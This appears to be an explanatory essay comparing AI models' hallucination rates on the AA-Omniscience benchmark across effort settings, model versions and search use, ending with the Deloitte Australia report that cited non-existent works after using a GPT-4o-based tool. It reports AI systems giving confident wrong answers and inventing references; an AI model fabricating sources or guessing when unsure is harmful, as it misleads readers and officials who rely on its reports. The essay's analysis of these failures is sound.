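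At the other extreme, a model can score well on this measure while knowing very little. On the older set of questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to almost none.

Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero, which requires more right answers than wrong ones. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, even though the firm had removed the easiest questions.

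### The same model at different effort settings

The firm tests many models at more than one effort setting, which is closer to an experiment. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy was 77 per cent at high effort, 78 at the next level up and 79 at maximum. Its net scores were 64, 65 and 67, which imply a wrong-answer rate of 12 or 13 per cent at every level. On the older questions, the previous version, Fable 5.1, gained one point of accuracy between its top two settings, and GPT-5.5 gained one point between high effort and the next level up.

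Each of these steps is small enough to be chance, since an accuracy of 78 per cent on 3,000 questions, with one attempt at each, has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. But all three models moved in the same direction, so a slight gain is more likely than none.

GPT-6 Astra's net score on the older questions did not improve beyond high effort. It was 44 at high effort, 43 at the next level and, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), another of the firm's articles, 43 at maximum. Yet the model wrote more than twice as much at maximum effort as at high across the firm's Intelligence Index, a wider set of tests that covers coding, science and office work. The model's page, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows that the overall index also rose little between those two settings, from 55 to 57. It rose much more between low and high effort, from 43 to 55. Zhao, Hooi and Ng likewise found that factual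 accuracy improves mostly with the first stretch of reasoning, which a comparison starting at high effort leaves out.

Gemini 4 Carbon is the only model here whose tendency to guess clearly changed with effort. Its hallucination rate was 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high. If its accuracy at medium effort was between 45 and 58 per cent, it gave about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions at that setting, compared with 4 or 5 at high. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B changed in the same direction in the controlled experiments, but by much more. Whether the additional wrong answers were worthwhile depends on how many right answers the extra effort added.

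When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Claude Fable, a different Claude model may answer it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, this happened in about 8 per cent of tasks across the index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The tests of Fable 5.2 also allowed this fallback, so its scores may combine answers from two models.

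### From one model to the next

Hallucination rates differ much more between models than between effort settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92 to 51 per cent and accuracy rose by 4 points. Astra's accuracy on that set was 63 per cent, so Sol's was about 59. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore halved, from about 38 per cent to about 19.

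Google's models changed differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55 per cent of the older questions correctly and had a net score of 33, which implies that it answered about 22 per cent of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon answered 50 per cent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15 per cent, so it answered about 7 or 8 per cent of all questions wrongly. Per 100 questions, it gave 5 fewer right answers and about 14 fewer wrong ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

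All four are reasoning models, so reasoning alone probably doesn't determine how often a model guesses. OpenAI and Google may have changed which replies earn a reward in training, as Shi, Zhao and Song did, but a benchmark can't separate the effect of that change from the effects of better training text or a larger model.

An older comparison also shows that knowledge and restraint do not always go together. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that larger open models tended to be more accurate, but that Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional chat model, had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate, 51 per cent, was one of the lowest at the time.

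Error rates also depend on the questions. Argon's rate was 15 per cent on the old set and 4 per cent on the revised one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51 to 50 per cent. One possible reason is that the revision corrected faulty questions. A model that answers only when it is confident makes few real mistakes, so errors in the answer key can account for a large share of its recorded mistakes.

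### With search

Tests without search overstate how often people see false answers in products that search the web. OpenAI built o3 to browse the web during its chain-of-thought, but the table of factual errors in its system card does not separate results with search from results without it. The best controlled evidence is still Zhao, Hooi and Ng's test of GPT-5 mini, in which longer reasoning helped only when the model could search.

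Results from Google's FACTS Leaderboard, a newer set of factual tests, appear to be similar. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools help, but that the best models still get about a third of facts wrong. The article is an AI-generated summary that its publisher warns may contain errors, so it is weak support for more exact claims.

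A final check is still needed when a model uses search, because the model may find the right paper and still copy its details incorrectly. In the *GhostCite* tests, models checked references poorly even with web search.

### Invented references in a government report

In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee for a government report on the computer system behind welfare penalties. An academic at the University of Sydney had noticed that the report cited works that do not exist. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o.

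GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so if it wrote the false references, a model can produce them without being trained in long reasoning. The case can't show whether a reasoning model would have invented more or fewer. To find out, researchers would need the original prompts, a record of whether the tool could search, and the results of running the same requests with reasoning on and off. They would also need a count of the reports prepared with similar tools without a problem, because only the failures make the news.

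Cases like this one also over-represent fabrications, because searching for the title reveals an invented paper but not a false journal like those in Niimi's lists.
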